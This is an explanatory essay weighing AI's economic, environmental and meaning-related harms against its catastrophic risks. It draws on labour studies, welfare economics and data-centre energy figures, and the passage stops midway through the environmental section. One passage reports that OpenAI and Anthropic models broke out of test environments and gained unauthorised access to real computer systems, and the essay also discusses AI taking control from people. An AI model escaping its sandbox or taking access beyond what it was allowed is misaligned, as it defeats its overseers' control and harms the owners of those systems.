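# Do AI's effects on the economy, the environment and meaning deserve the same moral priority as its catastrophic risks?

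## The dispute and what equal priority would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming, translating or reading an X-ray. As companies and governments have adopted these systems, two moral worries have grown. The first is about ordinary life, including what happens to jobs and incomes when AI does more of the work, how much energy, water and land its computers use, and whether people lose a sense of purpose when a machine does what they used to do. The second is about catastrophe, which many researchers think AI systems could become powerful enough to cause. Some think it could be human extinction.

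Governments, charities and scientists that work on one of these problems usually have less time and money for the other, so they must judge how strong a claim each has on their effort and resources. A problem's *moral priority* is the strength of that claim compared with the claims of other problems.

### Two groups of concern

In Piaseczno, a town just outside Warsaw, residents have been protesting against a planned data centre, a building full of the kind of computers AI runs on. The local waterworks estimates that it could use up to 286 cubic metres of water a day, roughly what a housing estate of two to three thousand people needs, according to Spider's Web's *Widły na superinteligencję. Jak strach przed AI rodzi nowy populizm* (2026). It would also have 112 cooling units, each with a noise level of up to 93 decibels. The developer and its experts reply that even people living within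 100 metres have nothing to worry about. Even if the residents are right, the harm would come from the building doing what its owners built it to do, not from a malfunction or an attack.

*Structural effects* are changes to economic life, the environment and meaning that come from widespread AI use rather than from a single accident or attack. "Meaning" here is people's sense that their lives and activities have a point. The effect on one town's water is a small instance, and the concern is about the sum of many such instances. Some structural effects are good, such as cheaper goods and better medicine.

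The other group has an example from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring. Nothing close to a catastrophe followed, but people were alarmed by the thought of a far more capable system doing the same thing. *Capability risks* are risks of catastrophe from what powerful AI systems can do, through misuse (such as a terrorist getting expert help to make a pathogen) or loss of human control.

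A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover from it. An *existential risk* is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might kill hardly anyone and still count as existential, because the loss would be permanent.

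Comparing a fairly certain harm with an uncertain disaster also requires a way to account for probability. The usual method is to calculate *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a dam has a 1% chance of bursting this year and would kill 2,000 people if it did, its expected toll is 0.01 × 2,000, or 20 deaths. A road that kills 20 people every year has the same expected toll. Whether a decision-maker ought to treat the dam and the road alike is a moral question that this calculation does not settle.

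Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used "structural" in a wider sense, not limited to effects on jobs, the environment and meaning. They objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's act. They compared AI with the railways before the First World War. On one reading of that war's origins, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted, even though the trains ran as intended. AI might undermine nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it lets one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state may fear losing its power to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the war that follows need not involve any AI weapon.

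Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list labour displacement, monopoly and the erosion of privacy as structural, so their category contains some of the structural effects defined above, plus nuclear escalation and conflict in cyberspace. A nuclear war that came about in this way would be a structural risk in their sense, but not a structural effect in the narrower sense used here. It also fits only awkwardly among capability risks, since nobody would have misused an AI system or lost control of one. Some possibilities therefore do not fit clearly into either group, and these may include some of the worst.

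### How the quarrel developed

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on artificial neural networks underlies much of today's AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. In PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he listed several, including job losses and productivity gains that might only help the rich. Because plenty of others were discussing these dangers, he focused instead on the risk of AI far more intelligent than people taking control from them.

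Another interviewer asked Hinton whether he wished he had given more support to earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru. Gebru, a computer scientist who studied racial and social bias in AI, had lost her position at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* reproduces the exchange, in which Hinton answered that the whistleblowers' concerns were not as "existentially serious" as machines outgrowing human intelligence and taking over. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google forced out soon after Gebru, criticized his warnings in Fortune (2023), calling it "a privilege" to jump past discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

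On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence which holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and more than a hundred professors of AI. The statement does not mention wages, water or purpose, so a person could sign it and also believe that mass unemployment is just as urgent. Some signatories still hold the view they signed. For example, Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that it would be "irresponsible" not to talk about existential risk.

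Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, revived the argument on 8 September 2026 when he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. He wrote that the companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) and that the people building it believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A qualification he gave CNN got less attention. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he said current models pose no risk of extinction and that the worst they can do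 is hack into something and damage infrastructure.

Critics, including Branko Marcetic in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), answered that the real harms are already here. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), saw the warnings as a kind of advertising, since a machine that could end the human race sounds worth enormous investment. (Coxon had anticipated this charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".) Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, listed energy-hungry data centres, displaced jobs, stolen intellectual property and a flood of low-quality machine-made content, and noted that none of these requires AI powerful enough to eliminate anyone. Gebru, in a Wired interview that Salon quotes, said the "really existential" dangers are AI in weapons that armies are using now and a climate catastrophe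 that technology companies could make worse. She also complained of bosses who use AI as an excuse to get rid of workers.

Gebru seems to use "existential" to mean a deadly threat that already exists, while Hinton and Coxon use it in the technical sense, to mean the end of humanity. The exchange is heated partly because they use the word differently.

The critics' lists also mix different sorts of harm. The main example in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* is Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. If his account is right, that is a grave and deliberate wrong, not a by-product of AI's spread through the economy. The same is true of the pornography on Mitchell's list. Lost jobs and data centres are structural effects, and their priority has to depend on their own size and character,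 whatever one concludes about Lavender. The essay in The Nation also takes some capability risk seriously. It grants that the researchers' fears are not all fearmongering, calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons, and argues that governments should nationalise the companies.

Neither side had given way by November. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington State public affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI safely. It also includes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because AI will stand between people and most of what they read and hear. LeCun is also ranking AI's dangers, but he puts a different one first.

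### What the label "near-term against long-term" hides

People often describe this as a quarrel between near-term and long-term concerns. The label is older than the Statement, and so is the best criticism of it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the definitions in circulation and found that writers were packing four separate matters into one pair of words:

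- the kind of AI system involved, from those in use today to much more advanced ones;
- the timing of the impacts, from immediate to far in the future;
- their certainty, from well understood to speculative;
- their extremity, that is, whether to look at impacts of every size or only at very large ones.

All four are matters of degree. "Long-term" tends to suggest advanced systems, distant effects, great uncertainty and enormous stakes, while "near-term" suggests the opposite. But a single case can combine features of both. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices of current algorithms could have lasting, even irreversible, consequences for inequality, which would be a very long-lasting impact from a present-day system. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, citing Wired, reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical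 of the industry, has warned that using AI models in running nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. In that case, the possible impact is extreme even though the AI is of today's kind.

The "long-term" label has also become more misleading since 2020. Coxon, who is on the "long-term" side, calls the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", while a data centre that opens next year may draw water and power for decades. If he is right about the timing, the supposedly distant risk will arrive before most of that data centre's environmental effects. He may be wrong, but calling the risk "long-term" is not evidence that he is.

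It also causes people to answer arguments that nobody made. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing survey data in which most experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it would come soon. On this reading, the two sides disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

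Something similar happens in this dispute. Hinton's remark about seriousness is a claim about extremity, while Khlaaf's complaint that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence is about certainty. Both could be true. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between working on what is extreme and working on what is well understood contributes a lot to the division between the two camps. They add that some differences are moral and have nothing to do with forecasts. Someone who thinks the worst-off come first is likely to prioritize AI's effects on social justice, whatever she believes about certainty or extremity.

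### Four things "the same priority" could mean

A minister, a philanthropist and a union leader could all sign a declaration giving structural effects and capability risks the same moral priority, and each mean something different by it.

*Equal badness* is the most literal reading, on which the harms are as bad as each other. This could mean that the outcomes would be equally bad if they happened, or that they are equally bad in expectation, when weighted by their probability. Hardly anyone thinks widespread job loss would be as bad as human extinction if both happened. It is an open question whether a very likely loss of jobs is as bad in expectation as an unlikely extinction. The answer depends on the probabilities and on how much one thinks extinction would destroy.

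*Equal total resources* means the same budget, or the same number of people working on each set of problems. How bad a problem is and how much to spend on it are only loosely connected. A town council may regard a burst dam as far worse than potholes and still be right to spend more on potholes each year, because inspecting a dam is cheaper than mending roads.

*Equal value of the next dollar* means that an extra unit of effort would do as much good on either problem. This kind of priority, called *marginal priority*, depends heavily on what other people are already doing. One more person may do little good on a huge problem that thousands of well-funded people are already working on.

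*Equal standing as a duty* concerns obligations rather than amounts. It means that neither of two concerns cancels the obligation to deal with the other. A state, for example, owes its citizens both fair trials and defence against invasion. It spends very different sums on the two, and invasion would be the greater disaster, but the government may not close the courts on the grounds that the army matters more.

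Someone can accept one of these and reject the rest. For example, they can consistently hold that extinction would be incomparably worse than mass unemployment and that a charity's next dollar should go to preventing it, but also that unemployment should get the larger public budget because supporting people costs a lot, and that the state must look after displaced workers in any case. Much of the public argument is easier to understand when these meanings are kept separate. Hinton's comment was about badness. Mitchell's reply, that he was skipping over people whom AI harms now, reads more naturally as a claim about duty, and someone could accept both points. The Statement on AI Risk calls for "a" global priority rather than the top one, which also sounds like a claim about standing.

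### Who is doing the ranking

The right ranking depends on who has to act on it. A state can pass laws, raise taxes and work on many problems at once through different ministries. It also has obligations to its own citizens that a foreign foundation lacks. For a state, the natural questions are about total budgets and duties.

A donor's gift is usually small compared with what others spend on a problem, so the donor's choice depends almost entirely on how much good the next dollar would do. The donor only has to find where more money would help most, given what the world already spends, and doesn't have to decide how the world should divide its whole budget.

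An AI laboratory helps to create the risks on both lists. If it spends money to stop its own model from breaking into other people's computers, that is closer to a factory cleaning up its waste than to charity. A duty not to cause harm may therefore bind it even where a donor could do more good by working on another problem. But Coxon described Anthropic as a company that understands the stakes and is still stuck in a race because it believes that no one else will act responsibly. Seven years earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described this sort of trap, noting that in many situations the level of risk stays about the same even when one actor behaves better. A laboratory could then have the right priorities and still change little by acting on them alone, so the priorities that matter would be those of the states that can bind all the laboratories together.

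An individual researcher has only one career and cannot divide it among many problems, so which problem they should choose depends heavily on their skills. A labour economist who concludes that capability risks come first in general may still do more good by studying wages.

### Working out the value of the next dollar

For marginal priority there is a standard formula, which people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources) use to compare problems. It divides the question into three factors:

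good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

*Scale* is the good that comes from solving one per cent of the problem. *Tractability* is the percentage of the problem that a one per cent increase in resources would solve. *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources, so it is larger when fewer people are working on the problem. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar.

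In an example with invented numbers, solving problem A completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, and the world spends $1 billion a year on it. Solving problem B completely would be worth 100 units, and the world spends $10 million a year on it. A is therefore ten times larger and already gets a hundred times the money. The example also assumes that the problems are equally tractable, meaning that at any level of spending, one per cent more money solves a tenth of one per cent of either problem.

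A donor has $100,000 to give. Giving it to B would raise spending on B by 1%, which would solve 0.1% of a problem worth 100 units and so do 0.1 units of good. Giving it to A would raise spending on A by 0.01%, which would solve 0.001% of a problem worth 1,000 units and so do 0.01 units of good. A is the larger problem, but it has one tenth of B's marginal priority.

If *S* is the value of solving the whole problem, *t* its tractability and *R* current spending, the value of the next dollar is *S* × *t* ÷ *R*. Because tractability is assumed to be constant, doubling *R* halves the good that the next dollar does. With A's budget fixed at $1 billion, the donor should stop preferring B once B's budget has grown to $100 million, because the next dollar then does as much good on either problem. On these assumptions, problems of different sizes cannot have both equal budgets and equal marginal value.

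The example leaves open which of the two concerns is A. If capability risks were both larger and less well funded, scale and neglectedness would favour the same concern, and the crowding in the example would not arise. The result also depends heavily on the example's assumptions. Tractability may be far from equal. Hinton himself told CNN (2023) that it was not clear to him that "we can solve this problem", and a large enough shortfall in tractability could cancel a tenfold advantage in scale. Returns also need not fall smoothly. Half the money needed to inspect every large AI data centre in the world might buy almost no safety if the other half of the centres went uninspected.

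Counting what people already spend on each problem is also hard. AI's economic effects are among the best-funded problems in the world if ordinary unemployment insurance counts as spending on them, but they may be badly neglected if only programmes designed with AI in mind count. Spending on catastrophic risk is similarly ambiguous, because work that makes a model follow instructions reliably both reduces the risk of losing control of it and makes it a better product. Even people who agree on the moral questions can reach answers that differ by a factor of a hundred if they draw these boundaries differently.

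## Economic effects: lost work, lower wages and concentrated wealth

The size of AI's economic harm depends on what counts as harm. People who talk of AI "taking jobs" often have four different losses in mind, and a worker can suffer any one of them without the others.

Suppose a translation agency starts using AI. One translator loses her job but may find another at the same pay within a week, losing hardly any income. A colleague keeps his job but loses income because his rate per page is halved. Inequality can grow without anyone getting poorer, for example if the owner's income doubles and everyone else's rises by 2%. Workers' bargaining power, meaning their ability to get better terms by threatening to leave, can shrink even if jobs and pay stay the same, because an owner who could replace the staff with software risks little by refusing them a pay rise.

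Pay can lose buying power even when unemployment is low, as it did in the United States at the end of 2026. Unemployment fell to 4% in November, the lowest rate since January 2025, although employers cut 6,000 jobs and 178,000 people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that new weekly claims for unemployment benefit dropped to 181,000, the fewest since 1969. But average hourly pay had risen by only 3.0% in a year when inflation was near 4%, a comparison that Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026) attributes to an economist at the jobs site Glassdoor.

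None of these numbers isolates AI's effect. Retirements and Donald Trump's restrictions on immigration mean fewer people are competing for work, and the boom in AI investment has created blue-collar jobs, as the Los Angeles Times notes. Finding AI's part in any of the four losses requires an account of how AI affects wages.

### How AI can raise output and lower wages

Economists usually analyse automation with a *task model*, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When AI improves, it takes over some tasks, which reduces the demand for labour. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and the firm needs more people for the remaining tasks. And it creates new tasks, such as checking a machine's translations. Wages can rise or fall,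 depending on the relative size of these effects.

Online freelance work, where contracts are short and demand changes quickly, is an early example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research that found demand for writing and translation fell sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. On one platform, writing jobs fell by 2% within four months and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%, so job counts alone would have missed more than half of the loss.

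*Labour's share* is the part of a country's income that goes to people for work rather than ownership. The average wage is this share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60% to 50%, the average wage still rises if output per worker grows by more than 20%. A falling share means that owners are gaining faster than workers, but workers are not necessarily getting poorer.

Whether the share could fall all the way towards zero depends on how easily machine work can stand in for human work. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. It is the percentage by which firms increase their use of machine work relative to human work when machine work becomes 1% cheaper by comparison. In a standard model with a constant σ,

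workers' income ÷ machine owners' income = *c* × (*L* ÷ *K*)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

where *L* is the amount of human work, *K* the amount of machine work and *c* a constant. Suppose machine work becomes a hundred times more plentiful while human work stays the same. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½ and workers' income falls to a tenth of what it was relative to the owners'. If σ is ½, the exponent is −1 and workers' relative income rises a hundredfold, because human work has become the bottleneck and everyone with machines needs some of it. So labour's share tends to zero when σ is above 1 and machine work keeps growing relative to human work.

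Even then, wages in this model keep rising, but more slowly than output. Wages collapse if machines can do everything people can do and keep getting cheaper. No firm would pay an accountant $30 an hour for work that software does equally well for $4. New tasks would not help the accountant, since the software could do those too. Some demand for people would probably remain where customers specifically want a human, as in a nursery or at a concert, but it might support far fewer workers than there are now.

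Most of the income in that world would go to whoever owned the machines. If everyone owned an equal share of them, nobody would lose income when wages disappeared. The fear of concentrated wealth comes from adding the assumption that ownership would be very unequal, as it is today.

### What has happened to young workers so far

Irene Chang graduated in engineering from Georgia Tech in May 2026. By August, when KERA News reported on her in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), she had sent about 450 applications and done about 19 interviews without getting an offer. She thinks AI may be part of the reason. Whether AI is making it harder for recent graduates to find jobs is now the most closely studied question about AI and work.

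The main evidence on her side comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of American firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three grew by about 10%. Their headline figure is that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

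This does not mean that a fifth of these young people are out of work. Someone who becomes a physiotherapist's assistant instead of a programmer widens the gap without ever being unemployed, by lowering employment in one occupation and raising it in the other. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by 1.9%. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing them at a higher rate.

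The pattern across occupations fits the task model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of people's requests to Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks outright from those where it mostly helps people do them. Young people's employment fell in the first group. For workers over 40, employment grew faster in the second. The researchers describe these patterns but do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

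Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work is a more likely cause than AI. A firm hires a beginner partly for the experienced worker she will become, and when everyone works remotely she is harder to supervise and learns more slowly. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. When occupations are ranked on each measure, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean they were identical).

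To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When they considered each factor alone, much higher exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were juniors. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply, often to a size they could not distinguish from zero. On pay, Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask found new workers earning less in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent penalty in those exposed to AI.

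Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since added Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work to their analysis. The table shows their estimates of how much employment changed for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between those occupations.

| What the estimate allows for | Relative change in employment (percentage points) | Standard error |
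|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Remote work explains little of the gap here, while education accounts for about half. Graduates' prospects may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may have worsened them because language models can already supply the kind of textbook knowledge new graduates bring. The regression does not show which explanation is right. After controlling for all three factors, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the data are compatible with both the full effect and no effect.

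The timing makes it hard to blame AI alone for young workers' trouble finding jobs. The Census Bureau's working paper *You're (not) Hired* finds that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared, in the industries and states most exposed to AI, and that their employment there was down by 12% ten quarters later. Yet in September 2023 only 3.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey said they used AI. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* contrasts that figure with how early graduates' troubles began. The Harvard economist David Deming dates the drop in junior hiring to six months before ChatGPT, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). Some firms may have held back on hiring in anticipation of AI, or their staff may have used chatbots without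 the firm counting it. But something else probably also reduced hiring in 2022 and 2023. The gap has widened since then, and that is harder to attribute to the pandemic or to interest rates, which peaked long ago.

If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, the effect should be visible in the summer, when they enter the job market. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026 and found no spike. According to Infobae, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, within the previous four summers' range of 6.3% (2022) to 7.8% (2024). Including those who want a job but are not actively looking for one adds nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure shows no significant rise either.

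This is compatible with a 19% gap, because a graduate who takes a worse job than the one she trained for still counts as employed. Household survey data in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) suggest that the decline in exposed occupations falls on young workers without a degree. Among graduates in those occupations, the unemployment rate rose by 0.55 percentage points, but real hourly earnings also rose by about 2.6%.

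AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, though nobody has yet established by how much, and it has not caused mass unemployment. Both could change quickly. Procter & Gamble and Allstate announced large job cuts in November, with at least a hint that AI was the reason. An analyst quoted by Marketplace noted that until then, mostly technology firms had blamed AI. Fairlie and Wu themselves warn that the graduates of 2027 could fare worse than those of 2026.

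### What a lost job costs

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), gives the best-known estimates of how losing a job affects a person's earnings. They used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who had held a job for at least three years and then lost it in a mass layoff. They added up the earnings these men lost over the next twenty years, compared with similar men who kept their jobs, and discounted later losses by 5% a year. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years.

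A worker who earned $50,000 would lose $70,000 if laid off in a good year for the economy and $140,000 if laid off in a bad one. If AI displaced a million such workers, they would lose $70 billion or $140 billion in total, depending on the state of the labour market. The speed of displacement therefore matters. A million layoffs spread over ten years might leave unemployment low throughout, but if they came in one year along with many others, each worker could lose twice as much.

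These estimates may not fully apply to AI. Unemployment was high in those years because demand had collapsed, whereas AI might displace people during a boom. Most of the people it has affected so far missed out on a job rather than losing one. Lambert and Schindler point out that a prolonged shortage of early-career jobs can do lasting harm to a whole cohort, since beginners gain much of their skill at work, but the figures above do not measure that loss.

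### Why the same dollar weighs more in some hands

AI could easily make a country richer on average while making many of its people poorer. Judging that outcome would mean weighing the dollars some people lose against the dollars others gain, and there are two separate reasons not to weigh them equally.

One is *diminishing marginal utility*. An extra $1,000 does more for a cleaner than for a millionaire, because the cleaner spends it on things she needs more. A common way to model this makes wellbeing proportional to the logarithm of income, so that equal percentage changes count equally. Take a worker whose income falls from $30,000 to $20,000, and an investor whose income rises from $1 million to $1.5 million:

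- the worker's change is ln(20,000 ÷ 30,000) = −0.405;
- the investor's change is ln(1,500,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = +0.405.

Together, the two are $490,000 richer, but their combined wellbeing is no higher. If two workers take that cut for every investor who gains, total wellbeing falls even as national income rises sharply.

The logarithmic model is one case of a more general model, in which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income raised to a power η. With η at 0, every dollar counts the same, and the investor's gain is fifty times the worker's loss. With η at 1, the model is logarithmic, and the gain and loss are equal. With η at 2, the worker's loss is fifty times the investor's gain. People who agree on every fact about AI and wages can therefore disagree about whether its effects are good on the whole, because they disagree about how fast the value of an extra dollar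 falls as income rises.

The other reason is moral. *Prioritarians* hold that a given gain or loss in wellbeing matters more when it happens to someone who is worse off. They apply this extra weight after the logarithm has converted money into wellbeing. For them, the worker's loss of 0.405 outweighs the equal gain, because she had less to begin with. The theory does not specify how much more her loss should count, so that is a matter of judgement.

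Some of the gains from AI go to people with ordinary incomes, so neither reason settles the matter against it. If cheaper goods and faster growth raise real income by 1%, each person gains about 0.01 on the logarithmic measure, and it takes 41 such gains to offset the loss to one worker whose income falls by a third. Total wellbeing therefore rises if one worker in fifty suffers that loss and the rest gain 1%, but falls if one in thirty does. Cheaper goods also help the displaced worker, but the prices of what she buys would have to fall by a third to make up for her lost income. AI seems more likely to lower prices that much for software and legal advice than for rent.

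### Whether the economic harm deserves high priority

People who give AI's economic effects high priority can point first to their scale. Wages are the main income of most working households, so a technology that lowered them broadly would affect more people than almost any other economic change. The harm could also come quickly, because a firm can install software much faster than a bookkeeper can retrain as a nurse. Institutions are poorly prepared, since unemployment insurance is meant for people between jobs and does little for someone whose occupation has disappeared. Governments also raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so a fall in labour's share of income would reduce that revenue just when more people needed help.

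The evidence so far only weakly supports the claim about speed. The gap widened quickly, from 15% to 19% in a year, but only for one age group in some occupations, and it has barely changed the national figures. The claim about institutions depends less on a forecast, because unemployment insurance already has gaps.

Sceptics answer that people have wrongly predicted the end of work before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that people stayed employed and real wages rose through earlier waves of technology because human abilities are so general. Workers moved to tasks the machines could not do. This record is good evidence about machines with narrow abilities but weaker evidence about AI, whose abilities may be becoming general too. If they do become general, workers may have no other tasks to move to.

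The people who were hurt also may not recover when the economy does. The men Davis and von Wachter followed lost years of earnings while American employment grew enormously, and the new jobs often went to other people.

It is also not yet clear that the new jobs are coming. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues in its subtitle that job losses appear before job creation, and it compares the jobs that different industries gained and lost after 2022. In one comparison, a group of industries gained more jobs at newly opened workplaces, by 5.69% of their 2019 employment. The standard error is 5.72, so the true difference could easily be zero. Figures like these neither refute nor yet support the expectation that AI will create as much work as it destroys.

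The sceptics have a better argument, which is that governments can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Suppose AI raises a country's output from 100 to 130 while labour's share falls from 60% to 40%. Total wages drop from 60 to 52, and owners' income rises from 40 to 78. Taxing the owners 8, about a tenth of their new income, and giving it to the workers would bring the workers back to 60 and leave the owners with 70. As long as AI increases total output, the winners can afford to compensate the losers, and a government can start paying even after the damage has begun, which makes this harm easier to repair than most disasters.

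But the workers in this example are better off only if someone collects the tax and pays it out. The owners have an incentive to resist, and workers who have lost their bargaining power have little power to demand it. If the profits arise in California and the lost wages in Manila, the Philippine government can't easily tax the profits. A transfer also replaces only income, not whatever else people got from working. It may leave them dependent on those who pay it, which could weaken their political power.

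So the remedy lowers the priority of the economic harm most where a capable state has both the winners and the losers inside its borders, and least in poor countries that sell office services abroad. Such a state could prepare by passing a law now that automatically starts extra support if employment in exposed occupations falls below a set level, and the law would cost almost nothing if employment never fell that far.

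## Environmental effects: energy, water, emissions and land

Compensation could repair much of AI's economic harm, but less of its environmental harm. A government can pay a town whose wells have run dry, but the money does not refill the wells. Estimates of the damage can look small or large depending on whether they cover a single question or all data centres. Google estimates that a typical chatbot question uses a few drops of water, while the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental energy body, expects data centres to use more electricity in 2030 than Japan does now.

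### From the mine to the scrapheap

AI runs on specialised chips made with metals such as copper, gallium and tungsten. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) cites research which found that 54% of the materials critical to technology come from the land of Indigenous or peasant communities, and 62% from areas prone to drought. Outsiders cannot trace the full footprint of a given chip, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, does not publish detailed data on its suppliers or processes.

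An AI company runs thousands of these chips for weeks or months to train a model. After that, each query requires a little more computation in a data centre. Nearly all the electricity the chips draw turns into heat. Removing the heat takes more electricity, and many centres also evaporate water to do it, which is then lost to the local supply. If the grid runs partly on coal or gas, the extra demand also increases carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions.

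AI chips could last about five years, but companies often replace them sooner with faster ones. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste by 2030. That is small beside the 62 million tonnes of electronics thrown away in 2022 alone. But only about 22% of such waste is known to have been recycled, and much of the rest ends up in landfills in developing countries, where mercury, arsenic and lead can leak out.

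### How much electricity, and how much of it is AI's

Most published figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs, stream films and run banks' websites. These used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill.) The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency raised that projection to 1,000 TWh in November 2026.

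AI's share is harder to estimate. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. It also expects these centres to account for about three quarters of the rise in total data-centre use from 485 to 950 TWh, or about 350 TWh. If their use triples, that increase is twice the starting amount, which would be about 175 TWh, a little over a third of what all data centres used in 2025. This estimate is rough because the projections come from different reports and some AI runs in ordinary centres.

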